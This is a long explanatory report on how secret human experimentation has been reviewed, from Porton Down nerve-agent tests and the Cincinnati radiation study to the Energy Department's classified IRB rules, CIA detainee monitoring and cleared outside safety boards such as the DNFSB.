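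People still dispute what Maddison agreed to. His family said scientists had tricked him into thinking he was helping to find a cure for the common cold, while the government maintained that he had given informed consent, according to The Independent's *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death*. The Ministry of Defence planned to challenge the new verdict but settled in February 2006 and accepted the verdict on the basis of gross negligence. Gross negligence concerns how carefully the scientists ran the test, so the settlement didn't resolve what Maddison knew. Other veterans said nobody had told them which chemicals they would receive or what the risks were, according to *Porton Down tests declared unethical*, a statement from their lawyers, Leigh Day. In 2008 the ministry apologized and agreed to pay £3 million to 360 of them.

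Dstl still maintains that the volunteer program has always met "the highest ethical standards of the day." This is the most favorable version of the norms explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's settlement. The ministry accepted that the scientists had been grossly negligent in 1953, not just that they fell short of modern standards. The Nuremberg Code, which made voluntary consent essential, was already nearly six years old. Norms may explain some of what happened at Porton, but they don't excuse giving Maddison two-thirds of a dose that had just put another man in a coma.

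### Cincinnati

Between 1960 and 1972 the radiologist Eugene Saenger and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati gave whole-body or partial-body radiation to 88 patients with advanced cancer, by the Department of Defense's count. Two reviews at the time counted 82. The department paid for laboratory and psychological tests on the patients. It wanted to find a marker in body fluids that would show how much radiation a soldier had absorbed, and later also to learn how radiation affected thinking and emotion. The researchers never found a marker.

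Doctors had some medical reason to try total-body irradiation. It was already accepted for leukemia and lymphoma, according to ACHRE's *What is TBI?*, and they had few good options for cancers that resist radiation, such as those of the breast, lung and colon. New cobalt machines could also deliver radiation deeper into the body. But without a way to support bone marrow, a dose large enough to shrink a resistant tumor could kill the patient. By the late 1960s chemotherapy looked more effective, and interest in total-body irradiation was fading.

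The doses at Cincinnati ran from 16 rads in the first year to as much as 300 later. A single dose of about 125 rads moderately suppresses a healthy person's bone marrow, and sick people can fare worse. The researchers looked for patients in fairly good physical condition, mostly with normal blood counts, whose tumors were not especially sensitive to radiation. Those criteria suit a study of radiation injury at least as well as a test of a cancer treatment.

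None of this was classified. The team's 1971 progress report to the Pentagon, *Radiation Effects in Man*, by Saenger, Silberstein and colleagues, is marked "unclassified" and names the Defense Nuclear Agency as its sponsor. In an earlier report, Saenger, Friedman and colleagues wrote that the work followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's 1964 code for research on people.

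But the patients did not know that the Pentagon was involved. When a reporter for The New York Review of Books asked Saenger in 1972 whether he had told them, he answered "No" and pointed out that the medical college's human research committee had approved the whole protocol. Saenger had also written that informed consent was a "visionary goal" and that the physician alone was responsible for protecting the subject. He seems to have treated the committee's approval as a substitute for telling patients who was paying and why.

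Some of the university's faculty had worried since 1966 about the doses and about what Saenger told his patients. Their concerns, which appear in documents released later, did not stop the work, according to O'Connor's *Historian revisits a battlefield of Cold War medicine* (2010).

The Washington Post made the project public in October 1971. A Pentagon spokesman said the report was essentially correct and that the research had been going on for about 11 years, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Cancer patients used in nuclear defence study*. Martha Stephens, who taught English at the university, read about the project in a short Village Voice article, pressed the university for details, and published what she found.

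Several groups then reviewed the project within a few months of each other:

| Reviewers | Relation to the project | What they examined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology | Saenger's professional colleagues, asked by Senator Mike Gravel | Whether the work met the clinical standards of the time | The design, conduct and choice of patients were sound, and the consent procedure was valid and thorough. |
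| Faculty committee | Members of the same medical college, appointed by its dean | Scientific content, methods and handling of data | The science had no problems, and nothing suggested that Pentagon money depended on using Pentagon ideas. |
| Three members of the Junior Faculty Association | Same university | The purpose of the work and its effect on patients | The main purpose was to study radiation injury for the Pentagon. The treatment was a major cause of death, and the university should cancel the project. |

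The reviewers disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The dean had asked the faculty committee about science and method, so a favorable answer was little evidence that patients understood what they had joined. The radiologists did consider consent, but they compared Saenger's procedure with federal recommendations and with what most cancer centers did, a standard that any sufficiently common practice will meet.

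The junior faculty had strong evidence for their claims about disclosure, since Saenger himself confirmed the main fact, but weaker evidence that radiation was a major cause of death. ACHRE later noted that some patients died soon after treatment with symptoms of acute radiation sickness, but it could not say whether the radiation had hastened their deaths, because that would have required reviewing individual medical histories.

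Even the faculty committee, which found nothing wrong with the science, recorded that most of the patients were Black and poor, and that some had relatively low IQ scores. The Department of Defense says this reflected the patient population of Cincinnati General Hospital. That may explain the selection, but it doesn't make it fair. An ethics reviewer would still ask why the burden of a military study fell on people who depended on a public hospital.

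The historian Gerald Kutcher, a former radiation physicist, has counted nine investigations of the project. According to O'Connor's account of Kutcher's work, the members of ACHRE were badly split over Saenger and could not distinguish his practices from those of his peers. This is fairly good evidence for the norms explanation. If investigators with access to the files couldn't tell a notorious project from ordinary cancer research of the time, the project's unusual sponsor probably didn't cause its poor consent.

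Openness did help critics once they started looking. The Pentagon had no secret to protect, so it could confirm the story immediately. A senator could ask for a review, and junior staff could publish a critique without breaking the law. The Pentagon offered to renew the contract, but the university refused, and the experiments ended in March 1972, about five months after the first press reports. The patients' families later sued, and in 1999 a federal judge approved a $5.4 million settlement, according to Deseret News' *Radiation victims get $5.4 million*. O'Connor puts the settlement at $3.6 million.

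But that process took eleven years to begin. The faculty committee said that everything reported to the Pentagon was unclassified and publicly available, while the junior faculty complained that in ten years the team had issued no reports to anyone else. Both could be true, because only people who know an unclassified report exists can look for it in a sponsor's files. The patients and their families had the most reason to look, but they didn't know the Pentagon was involved.

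### A committee that controlled the supply

Around the time its officials were hiding the plutonium injections, the AEC was running one of the period's stricter review systems for research that was mostly open. According to ACHRE, the Manhattan Project announced in the journal Science in June 1946 that it would supply radioactive isotopes to researchers. Anyone who wanted to give these isotopes to a person needed approval, and the AEC kept this rule when it took over in 1947.

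A researcher first applied to a committee at their own institution, which had to include at least three physicians or scientists with relevant expertise. If it agreed, the application went to the AEC's Subcommittee on Human Applications. Its few members decided most cases by mail and met formally once a year, according to ACHRE's *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution*.

The subcommittee's members could change their minds after approving an application. One application proposed giving children up to 1 microcurie of radioactive phosphorus per kilogram of body weight to measure their blood volume. Three of the four members approved it, and the AEC allocated the material. The fourth member's reply arrived late and led the subcommittee to reconsider. Three of the four now wanted to reject the application and ask the researcher to justify using children and to keep the dose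 below half a microcurie per kilogram.

The AEC could also enforce these decisions because it controlled the supply of isotopes. When the company Tracerlab used radioactive iodine in a human study without proper review, nobody was harmed, but the AEC threatened to stop sending it any isotopes, which would have put it out of business. Tracerlab's president told employees that anyone who did it again would automatically lose their job. An ethics committee that can only write a critical report has no comparable power.

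Local committees did much of the detailed review. ACHRE's *Local Oversight*, a study of records from four institutions, found that these committees required animal studies, set dose limits and sometimes asked for early results before letting an experiment continue. In 1955 researchers at the University of Michigan proposed giving healthy volunteers radiation doses above the permissible limit. The committee there could not decide whether this was justified, so it suggested more sensitive detectors, which might allow lower doses.

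They paid much less attention to consent. In 1953 the standard application form at Massachusetts General Hospital had no place to describe a consent procedure. Shields Warren of the AEC advised the Veterans Administration that its patients need not sign release slips, partly because the slips would draw "undue and unwholesome attention" to the use of isotopes. So patients in an open program also got less information because an official worried about publicity.

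The AEC allowed researchers at the Fernald State School in Massachusetts to give radioactive calcium to a ten-year-old who was expected to live only a few months, at fifty times the dose it allowed for the study's other subjects. The AEC's own rule for such patients required consent, but the school had written to parents about the study without mentioning radioactive tracers, and it counted silence as agreement.

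Consent rules tightened later, in the open. In 1956 the AEC limited experiments on healthy people to volunteers who had been told the study's purpose and the effects of radiation. By 1967 the Michigan committee required subjects to explain the experiment back to the researcher, to reveal any misunderstanding before they took part.

The subcommittee's membership helps distinguish between the two explanations. By March 1948 it included Joseph Hamilton, who had worked on the plutonium injections in California, and Albert Holland, who had wanted to keep medical research that might provoke claims out of the open literature. The isotope program had written applications, several reviewers and a credible threat, and under that system the members examined risk closely but didn't become much more interested in consent. Better procedures seem to have improved safety review, but ethics review improved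 only once attitudes changed.

The system had limits even on safety. ACHRE's *Findings 1-7* estimates that nontherapeutic studies with radioactive iodine exposed about 500 children to more than minimal risk and would cause 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer among them. Only fragments of the subcommittee's correspondence survive, and ACHRE could not establish whether every institution followed the rules. It also found no evidence of an equivalent system for external radiation, the kind Saenger used in the Cincinnati project, so that project fell outside the strongest review available.

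### Published studies that continued for years

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what disease they had, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Its doctors published results in medical journals while the study was running. Peter Buxtun, an employee, began objecting inside the agency in 1966, but the study ended only after he went to the press and the Associated Press ran the story in July 1972.

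Tuskegee was extreme but not unique. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, described 22 unethical studies in the New England Journal of Medicine. Most of the studies were by eminent professors who had published them in leading journals, and most had caused no great outcry, as the cancer specialist Samuel Hellman told O'Connor. The journals' readers were largely other doctors, who shared the authors' habits.

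These cases rule out secrecy as the main reason why researchers ignored consent. Openness didn't reliably lead to quick corrections. Staff at Cincinnati and in the Public Health Service were raising doubts in 1966, but both studies ran for about six more years. Porton Down changed its nerve agent tests about a year after Maddison's death. A likely reason for the difference is that Maddison was young and healthy, so his death could hardly have had another cause, whereas the Cincinnati patients were already dying of cancer, so anyone who wanted to continue could blame the disease.

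Secrecy made more difference to what outsiders could do. The Cincinnati and Tuskegee studies both ended within months of newspapers reporting on them. Beecher could compile a list of unethical studies because the researchers had published them, and his article helped build support for compulsory review boards. No outsider could have compiled such a list from Porton's files in 1966. Maddison's family waited 51 years for a public inquest, and by then many of the people who could have explained the decisions had presumably died.

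Secrecy therefore seems to have kept outsiders from correcting these failures more than it caused them in the first place. Insiders could fix an obvious danger, but they were much less likely to challenge a practice that everyone around them accepted.

### An undercover test of ordinary review boards

Norms have changed a great deal since research boards became compulsory, but a board can still fail in open work. *Human Subjects Research*, a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), describes an undercover test of three commercial IRBs. GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with false credentials and a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation to prevent internal scarring. They wrote a protocol with features that federal guidance associates with significant risk and sent it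 to the three boards.

Two of the boards refused the proposal. A member of one called it "the riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The third approved it and recorded that the gel was probably very safe. That board had not checked the investigators' false statement that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the gel for sale.

The GAO also created a fictitious IRB and advertised its services. A real research company sought its approval for a study on people.

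Three boards are far too few to give a failure rate, and all three were commercial, so they depend on fees from the companies whose studies they review. The test does show that a board can fail without any secrecy, by believing what an applicant writes. The approving board could have caught the lie by checking with the regulator. A reviewer of a secret project may have no independent party to ask, which makes the same mistake harder to avoid. The test also shows the value of a second opinion, since two boards saw the danger that the third missed. But when boards differ, a company working in the open can look for the most lenient one.

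Newer studies show that the effectiveness of review boards is rarely measured. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), examined 43 studies and found that boards often handled similar proposals differently. They found almost nothing on whether review protects participants. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration had inspected an average of 133 a year, and the health department's oversight office aimed for three or four routine inspections. The GAO recommended that the agencies work out how to judge whether boards are effective, which they had not yet done. Matching a civilian IRB is therefore a less demanding standard for a classified program's board than it sounds, because nobody knows how good civilian boards are.

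## The rules for classified human research since 1997

When ACHRE reported in October 1995, a federal agency could run a secret study on people as long as it followed the Common Rule. That policy lets a board waive consent in some circumstances and had no extra review for secret work. ACHRE accepted that classified research on people could serve important national security interests, but it thought such research should be a "rare event" and proposed five requirements for it. President Clinton replied on March 27, 1997, with a memorandum to federal departments and agencies. It appeared that May as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* in the Federal Register (1997).

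### From a panel of outsiders to one outsider

| Subject | ACHRE's recommendation (1995) | Clinton's memorandum (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Researchers obtain informed consent from every subject. | Agencies propose a ban on waiving consent. |
| Sponsor | Subjects learn which agency is behind the study. | The same, unless the agency's head finds that the risk is minimal and that naming the agency could compromise intelligence sources or methods. |
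| Secrecy | Subjects learn that the project involves classified research. | The same, with an explanation of what "classified" means. |
| Reviewers | An independent panel of experts and citizens, all from outside government and all with clearances. | An IRB that includes one cleared member from outside government. |
| Disagreement | No separate procedure. | Any board member can appeal against an approval. |
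| Final approval | The panel approves the study. | The agency's head personally approves each project after the board does. |
| Yearly count | Not among the five requirements. | The White House publishes the number of projects and subjects. |

Clinton kept most of ACHRE's recommendations on consent and disclosure but made a big change to who reviews the research. ACHRE wanted a panel on which only outsiders would vote, whereas Clinton's rules assign the review to an IRB, where the one outsider on a five-member board can be outvoted four to one.

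In *Protecting Future Human Subjects*, the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group set out the administration's response to ACHRE but gave no reason for dropping the panel. It rejected a similar panel that ACHRE had proposed for secret releases into the environment, arguing that a new body for such rare events would add bureaucracy without necessarily protecting the public any better. The same argument could apply to human research, since a standing panel would have little to do if secret studies were rare, but such a panel would also cost little to run.

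Clinton gave board members a right of appeal in place of the outsiders' votes. A member who opposes an approval can appeal to the head of the sponsoring agency, and then to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The director can decide the appeal or convene a new board of cleared people from outside government. A board like ACHRE's panel therefore meets only if a member appeals twice and the director chooses to convene it. Still, a single member can bring a secret project to a senior White House official, which a member of an ordinary IRB has no formal right to do. No such appeal has become public, so it is hard to say whether the right has made any difference.

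Clinton also wrote, in the introduction to the memorandum, that it required permanent records. The numbered instructions that follow contain no such requirement.

Like ACHRE's recommendation, the memorandum applies only to research involving classified information. It would not have helped the Cincinnati patients, because that project was not classified.

### The rule that agencies never issued

Most of the memorandum's terms were instructions to write a rule. Agencies, led by the health department's Office for Protection from Research Risks, had a year to amend the Common Rule for classified research. They never issued the amendments. The general revision of the Common Rule that they published in January 2017 still had no provisions for classified research.

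The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, did not settle whether the memorandum applied to it until June 2015, when its lawyers and those of its nuclear weapons agency concluded that it did. The department's *Notice of Intent to Develop Notice 443.1* describes the memorandum's requirements as additional to those in the department's regulations. The regulations would already have included these requirements if agencies had issued the rule.

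Read literally, the memorandum meant that this should have stopped all classified research on people from late March 1998. Clinton ordered that, starting one year after the memorandum's date, no agency could conduct or support such research without first issuing the Common Rule with his changes. The research continued, and nobody could use the memorandum to sue over it, because Clinton had included a standard clause that kept it from creating rights enforceable in court.

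A more generous reading is that an agency meets the memorandum's purpose by adopting the same terms in an internal order, which is roughly what the Energy Department has done. The drawback is that a department can rewrite an internal order on its own, whereas amending a regulation normally requires public notice and a chance to comment. The Energy Department has rewritten its terms twice since 2016.

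The yearly count seems to have failed too. Agency heads were supposed to send their figures to OSTP by September 30 each year, and its director was to publish the totals in the Federal Register. There is no sign that any director did. The public has instead seen two yearly lists from one department, both released under the Freedom of Information Act. Clinton wanted the count to ensure that classified research on people was rare, but these two lists cannot show whether it is rare across the government.

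### How the Energy Department changed the terms

The Energy Department set up a central board to review classified research in 2012, before its lawyers reached their conclusion, according to ORISE's *Human Subjects Research*, a page from the Oak Ridge institute that helps run the department's program. But the department did not write the terms of Clinton's memorandum into a directive until January 2016, almost nineteen years after he signed it, when it issued the Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016). An order, the Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2019), replaced that directive. A new version of the order, the Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), followed in August 2026.

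| Subject | 1997 memorandum | 2016 notice | 2019 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of consent | Agencies to propose a ban | Banned | Allowed in exempt categories | Allowed in exempt categories |
| Final approval | Agency head, personally | Institutional official | Institutional official | Institutional official |
| Last appeal | OSTP | OSTP | OSTP or the Director of National Intelligence | OSTP or the Director of National Intelligence |
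| Yearly summary | To OSTP, which publishes totals | To OSTP | To OSTP, the Director of National Intelligence or both | No requirement |
| Checks on boards that review classified work | Not covered | Every two years | Every two years | Every three years, as "consultations" |

Several protections have lasted. Under the 2026 order, a full board must review every classified study, even one that would be exempt or go to a single member in open research. The outsider must be present for that review, which is stricter than the memorandum, which requires only that the outsider belong to the board. Board members must decide whether subjects need classified information to give valid consent. The consent form must state which part of the research is secret.

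The records rule is also stronger than anything in Clinton's numbered instructions. The department must keep review records and key research records permanently. It must store copies of signed classified consent forms away from the researchers' office, and the researchers must tell subjects how to get a copy. People looking for evidence about the plutonium injections had no similar rule to rely on.

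The consent requirement is weaker than it was in 1997. A board can now waive consent if a study falls into a category that the Common Rule exempts in open research. These categories include many surveys and interviews, observation of public behavior, and some reuse of existing data. In the 2019 order, the department called them categories of "minimal risk" research. It dropped that phrase in 2026 but still refers to the same list.

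The department could defend the change on legal and practical grounds. Clinton's ban covered classified research "subject to" the Common Rule, and one can argue that exempt research is not subject to it. He also left open whether the exemptions should still apply to classified research, and told agencies to ask the public. In practice, researchers who reuse a large set of old records often can't ask everyone in it for consent. Even so, the department's 2016 notice had banned waivers and did not recognize the exemptions, so its officials had evidently thought a complete ban workable for at least three years.

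All three directives also drop the requirement that the agency's head personally approve each classified study. They give that power to the department's "institutional official," a senior executive from its biological and environmental research program, who decides whether to brief the energy secretary first. This official may well read the protocol more closely than a cabinet secretary would, because research is the official's job. But Clinton's version made a political appointee answerable for each secret study, and a secretary who has signed an approval can't later claim not to have known about it.

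The official who must approve the study also hears a dissenting member's first appeal. If that fails, the member can go to the secretary and then to either OSTP or the Director of National Intelligence. The order doesn't make clear who chooses between the two. The choice matters because the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, some of which sponsor the studies. Whoever hears the last appeal can still convene a new board, but its members now need to be outsiders only "to the extent possible."

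Some routine checks have loosened as well. In 2016 contractors had 48 hours to report what they had done about an incident in a classified study. The 2026 order requires "prompt" notice of unexpected problems, preferably within a week. In 2016 and 2019 the stated purpose of the department's visits, made every three years, was to assess compliance. The 2026 order describes them as collaborative consultations that produce recommendations.

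### Who sits on the classified board

The Central DOE IRB-Classified reviews all of the Department of Energy's intelligence-related research on people, classified or not. Its two co-chairs manage the department's human subjects programs, and one is from the nuclear weapons agency. The Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence provides the vice chair and the administrator. The office must also approve the work plan for any study that comes from another intelligence agency.

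A board's administrator usually prepares its papers and so has some influence over what members see. A good reason to give the job to the intelligence office is that its staff can handle secret files and are likely to notice if a proposal leaves something out. But this choice makes the board less independent. The institutional official appoints every member, two program managers who report to that official run the meetings, and the office that deals with the intelligence sponsors does the paperwork.

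The outsider, the one member who is there to represent the public, could also be a former colleague of the researchers. For unclassified studies, the 2026 order rules out current and former employees of the institution, and anyone with a close relative there. For classified studies, it rules out only current federal employees and current employees of contractors at the department's sites. Someone who retired from a weapons laboratory last year would apparently qualify. The looser test is understandable, because most people with a clearance got it by working for the government or a contractor.

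"Almost all" of the Department of Energy's classified research on people is for other federal sponsors, who pay the full cost, according to a 2015 departmental memo quoted in *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (Aftergood, 2016). The board is therefore somewhat separate from the agency that wants the results, as the AEC's advisers were when they turned down the Pentagon's radiation experiments in 1950. But the laboratories earn income from the work, and a sponsor who dislikes a board's decision may be able to take the study to another agency.

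### What the project lists reveal

Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, obtained the department's list for fiscal 2017 in August 2018. Secrecy News' *Classified Human Subjects Research Continues at DOE* (2018) counted "a dozen" projects, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Continue Classified Experiments on Humans* reported at least 12, with around 300 participants. But The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records, counted ten.

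The Department of Energy's one-page list for fiscal 2018 gives the number of open projects as 11, but its table has 17 rows because it also includes six projects that had ended. The counts for 2017 may differ for the same reason. The mix of open and ended projects also makes The Black Vault's reported rise from ten projects to eleven too uncertain to show a trend.

Of the 17 projects, five were classified in whole and 12 in part. Ten list a definite number of participants, totaling 387, and one, called Icarus, gives a range of 200 to 400, so these 11 projects have between 587 and 787 participants. The other six list only "N/A-Big Data," although Clinton had asked for the number of subjects in each project. The people in those projects' datasets could easily outnumber all the other participants.

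The department rated all 17 studies as minimal risk, which under the Common Rule means roughly the risk of ordinary life or a routine examination. Most of the titles, such as Tristan and Blue Dragon, don't indicate what was studied. A few are clearer, including two about bias in the software that people use to explore data visually. These studies look very different from the experiments of the 1940s. But the ratings come from the department's own review system, and no outsider can check them against the protocols. A minimal risk rating also makes a study eligible for the exception that lets a sponsor stay unnamed, and the list doesn't show whether any of the studies used it.

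This page took almost seven years to get, even though the department had marked the form unclassified and released it in full. John Greenewald, founder of The Black Vault, requested it in March 2019 and received it on January 22, 2026. By then every project on it had passed the date of its next scheduled review. Greenewald has requested the latest list, but there may be no new lists after the August order, which doesn't call for a yearly summary. The order requires staff to enter all research on people in a departmental database, including the classified studies that the 2019 order had left out, but it doesn't specify whether the public will be able to see those entries.

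### The Pentagon's version

The 2011 version of the Pentagon's policy, Instruction 3216.02, stayed closer to Clinton's memorandum on the two points where the Energy Department departed from it. The secretary of defense had to approve classified research on people, and boards could not waive consent. Both requirements applied only to research that was not exempt, so a study of existing data could avoid them. The Pentagon reissued the instruction in 2020. A statute also forbids the Pentagon, with limited exceptions, to spend money on experiments on people who have not consented in advance. Only Congress can change a statute, so the Pentagon's consent rule has a firmer basis than the Energy Department's.

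### Was the CIA's medical monitoring research?

All of these protections apply only if someone decides that an activity is research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning roughly findings that apply beyond the people studied. In 1953 the Army kept Operation TOP HAT away from review by calling it part of the men's duty. A similar dispute arose over the CIA's interrogation program after 2001.

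The CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and interrogated them using methods that included waterboarding, a form of controlled drowning, and keeping them awake for days. Its medical staff monitored the detainees, and the agency's inspector general examined this practice in 2004. Staff were told to document every use of the waterboard in detail, including how long it lasted, how much water the interrogators used and how the detainee looked between applications. The stated purpose was to inform later medical advice.

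Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group, argued in *Experiments in Torture* (2010) that this was illegal research on people because the CIA collected data systematically and applied the results to other people. The CIA had used its staff's observations to change the methods, for example by replacing plain water with a salt solution so that detainees who swallowed a lot of it were less likely to fall dangerously ill. Observations of some detainees also shaped the rules on sleep deprivation and on combining methods for others. Justice Department lawyers drew on these observations when they advised that the program was legal.

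The CIA replied that the report was wrong and that the agency had not done human subject research on any detainee. The definition of research partly supports this answer, because it depends on what an activity is designed to do, and the program's purpose was to get information out of prisoners. Medical staff who supervise something dangerous usually take notes and change the procedure when they see a problem. Hospitals routinely do this to improve care, and mostly don't treat it as research. Nobody has produced a protocol or a hypothesis from the CIA program.

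The group has the stronger argument on one point, which is that notes meant to guide the treatment of future detainees had a purpose beyond the care of the current one. It is a close question whether that purpose is enough to make the notes research, and no court has decided it. Former detainees and a dead detainee's family sued two psychologists who designed the program, and their claims included experimentation without consent, but the parties settled in 2017 before trial.

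If the monitoring of detainees was research, it broke almost every rule, starting with consent. A 1981 presidential order also bars intelligence agencies from research on people except under the health department's guidelines. If the monitoring was not research, no ethics board had any reason to review it, although the detainees' position was the same. The CIA's doctors knew that it mattered whether something counted as research. They considered using a sedative as a truth drug, but the agency dropped the idea. A history by the agency's medical chief, released in 2018, lists the ban on medical experiments on prisoners among the legal obstacles.

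Since then the government has made it easier to keep such activities away from a review board. The revised Common Rule does not count as research authorized operational activities in support of intelligence, defense and other national security missions, "as determined by each agency." An agency that wants to avoid ethics review can therefore make that determination itself, and if the activity is secret, few people will be able to challenge it.

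### AI work without human subjects

Most AI development would fall outside the rules even without that exclusion. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with or intervene on, or whose identifiable private information they use. Engineers who train a model to find missile launchers in satellite images have no human subjects, so nobody sends the project to an IRB. The same is generally true of a model trained on records that no longer identify anyone.

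The Energy Department has gone a little further than the Common Rule requires. It has special rules for "human terrain mapping," the study and modeling of societies where American forces operate or might operate. This work can become the basis for military action. It must use only data stripped of identities, and headquarters must approve the plan. Policies in 2016 and 2019 required the department to manage all such work as human research. The 2026 order instead calls for a case-by-case decision on whether the work is human research. A project to model the politics of a foreign region with AI could therefore now be reviewed by headquarters but not by an ethics board.

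Field tests are more likely to reach ethics review. The 2026 order requires a decision on whether a study is human research if the study deliberately changes people's surroundings, with or without their knowledge, or can't work without members of the public present. The department describes such studies as a common way to evaluate new technology in real conditions. A test of AI cameras in a public place could require this decision, but a test of the same software on stored video might not.

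When an AI project does reach a board, the board's task is narrow. Under the Common Rule, members should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. For example, the two projects on software bias in the 2018 list had 130 participants between them, and one collected logs of how people used the software. A board would check that the participants had agreed to take part and that the logs were secure. It would have no duty to ask what might happen to people analysts later investigated with the software.

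## Outside reviewers with security clearances

IRBs don't protect most of the people whom secret work on nuclear weapons or surveillance could harm. In both fields, governments have given security clearances to people outside a program and asked them to review it. The Energy Department's classified IRB needs only one outsider, whereas everyone on these bodies stands outside the work under review:

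| Body | Who chooses the reviewers | What they may see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safeguard Committee, 1947 | The AEC | Designs for new AEC reactors | Nothing |
| Drell panel on warhead safety, 1990 | A committee of Congress | Secret warhead data | Nothing |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Facilities, staff and information at nuclear weapons sites | A public answer from the energy secretary |
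| Cleared lawyers at the surveillance court | The court | What the court and the government let them see | Nothing |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Agency records on counterterrorism programs | Access, but no change in a program |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, from among senior judges | Records of how public bodies use surveillance powers | A refused warrant stops the surveillance |
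| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | The cabinet, on the prime minister's advice | Everything except cabinet confidences | Documents and explanations, but no change in a program |

### Reactors and warheads

The AEC built reactors and judged whether they were safe. In 1947 it formed the Reactor Safeguard Committee to evaluate new reactors that its laboratories and contractors proposed. The committee's chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, recalled that it was about as popular as a traffic cop, and as necessary, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*.

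The committee could only advise, but it saw designs before anyone had poured concrete. When Argonne National Laboratory wanted to build a powerful test reactor near Chicago, the committee objected to having it so close to a city, and the AEC built it on a remote site in Idaho. In 1950 the committee proposed a rule for how much empty land a reactor needed:

R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the radius of the empty zone in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern power reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need a radius of about 17 miles. The AEC later accepted much smaller zones for reactors inside strong containment buildings.

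The AEC also controlled what the public heard. In June 1956 the committee's successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC there was not enough evidence that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit could run safely there. The AEC withheld the letter and issued a construction permit in August. After the dispute became known, Congress established the committee by law and required it to publish its reports on license applications. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was hurt.

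In the spring of 1990 the nuclear weapons laboratories recommended keeping one type of missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers that stood ready on runways, because a fire could cause an accident. The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole arsenal. Their December report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), acknowledges that the government had already taken the missiles off those bombers temporarily, so the panel can't take credit for that change.

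The panel's main finding was that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than the designers had believed. It was especially worried about the W88, which the Navy was putting on its new Trident II submarine missile. The W88s sit around the missile's third-stage motor, whose fuel can detonate, and they use an explosive more sensitive to shock and fire than the type in some other modern weapons. An accident while a crew was loading a missile might therefore scatter plutonium or, less likely, cause a nuclear explosion.

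Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, gave a second congressional committee a more reassuring answer. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, he called the safety record "remarkably good" and the record on accidental nuclear explosions perfect over 45 years. His point is compatible with the panel's, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare accidents. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1 percent a year, there would still have been about a 64 percent chance of having none in 45 years.

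In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and ordered the elimination of nuclear artillery shells, which had also worried the laboratories. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), by the advocacy group Los Alamos Study Group, found that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the government had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War probably had more to do with this than the panel did. The W88 is a better test of the panel's influence because the Navy wanted to keep it. The Navy did keep it, and the warhead still contains the more sensitive type of explosive.

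### A safety board that lost its members

By the late 1980s, many people doubted that the Energy Department was protecting workers and neighbors at its weapons plants. Congress responded in September 1988 by authorizing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, according to a department presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The board gives independent advice to the energy secretary, who both operates and regulates the plants. The board says its five members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. It has no regulatory authority. The department can reject its recommendations but must answer them publicly, according to the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor.

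Requiring the department to answer the board's recommendations can be enough to make it act. In 2009 the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the Los Alamos plutonium facility could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation, removed flammable material and strengthened the building. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the board was still examining the facility in October 2025, when it sent the department another report.

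In May 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access. It let officials withhold papers written before a decision was final. It also excluded facilities that the department thought posed no serious danger beyond the site boundary, although an accident at one of them could still kill workers. The board objected and held public hearings. In December 2019 Congress guaranteed the board "prompt and unfettered access" and confirmed that its work covers worker safety, and the department rewrote its order in 2020. A body that relied on the department's goodwill could not have won this dispute, and even the board, which had a statute behind it, needed about nineteen months.

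The same 2019 law also weakened the board by stopping members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes. The board needs three members for a quorum. It fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in early 2025, and the president had not filled the other seats, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The acting chair, Thomas Summers, left on October 18, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). DNFSB's *Press Releases* showed no new member as of April 2026.

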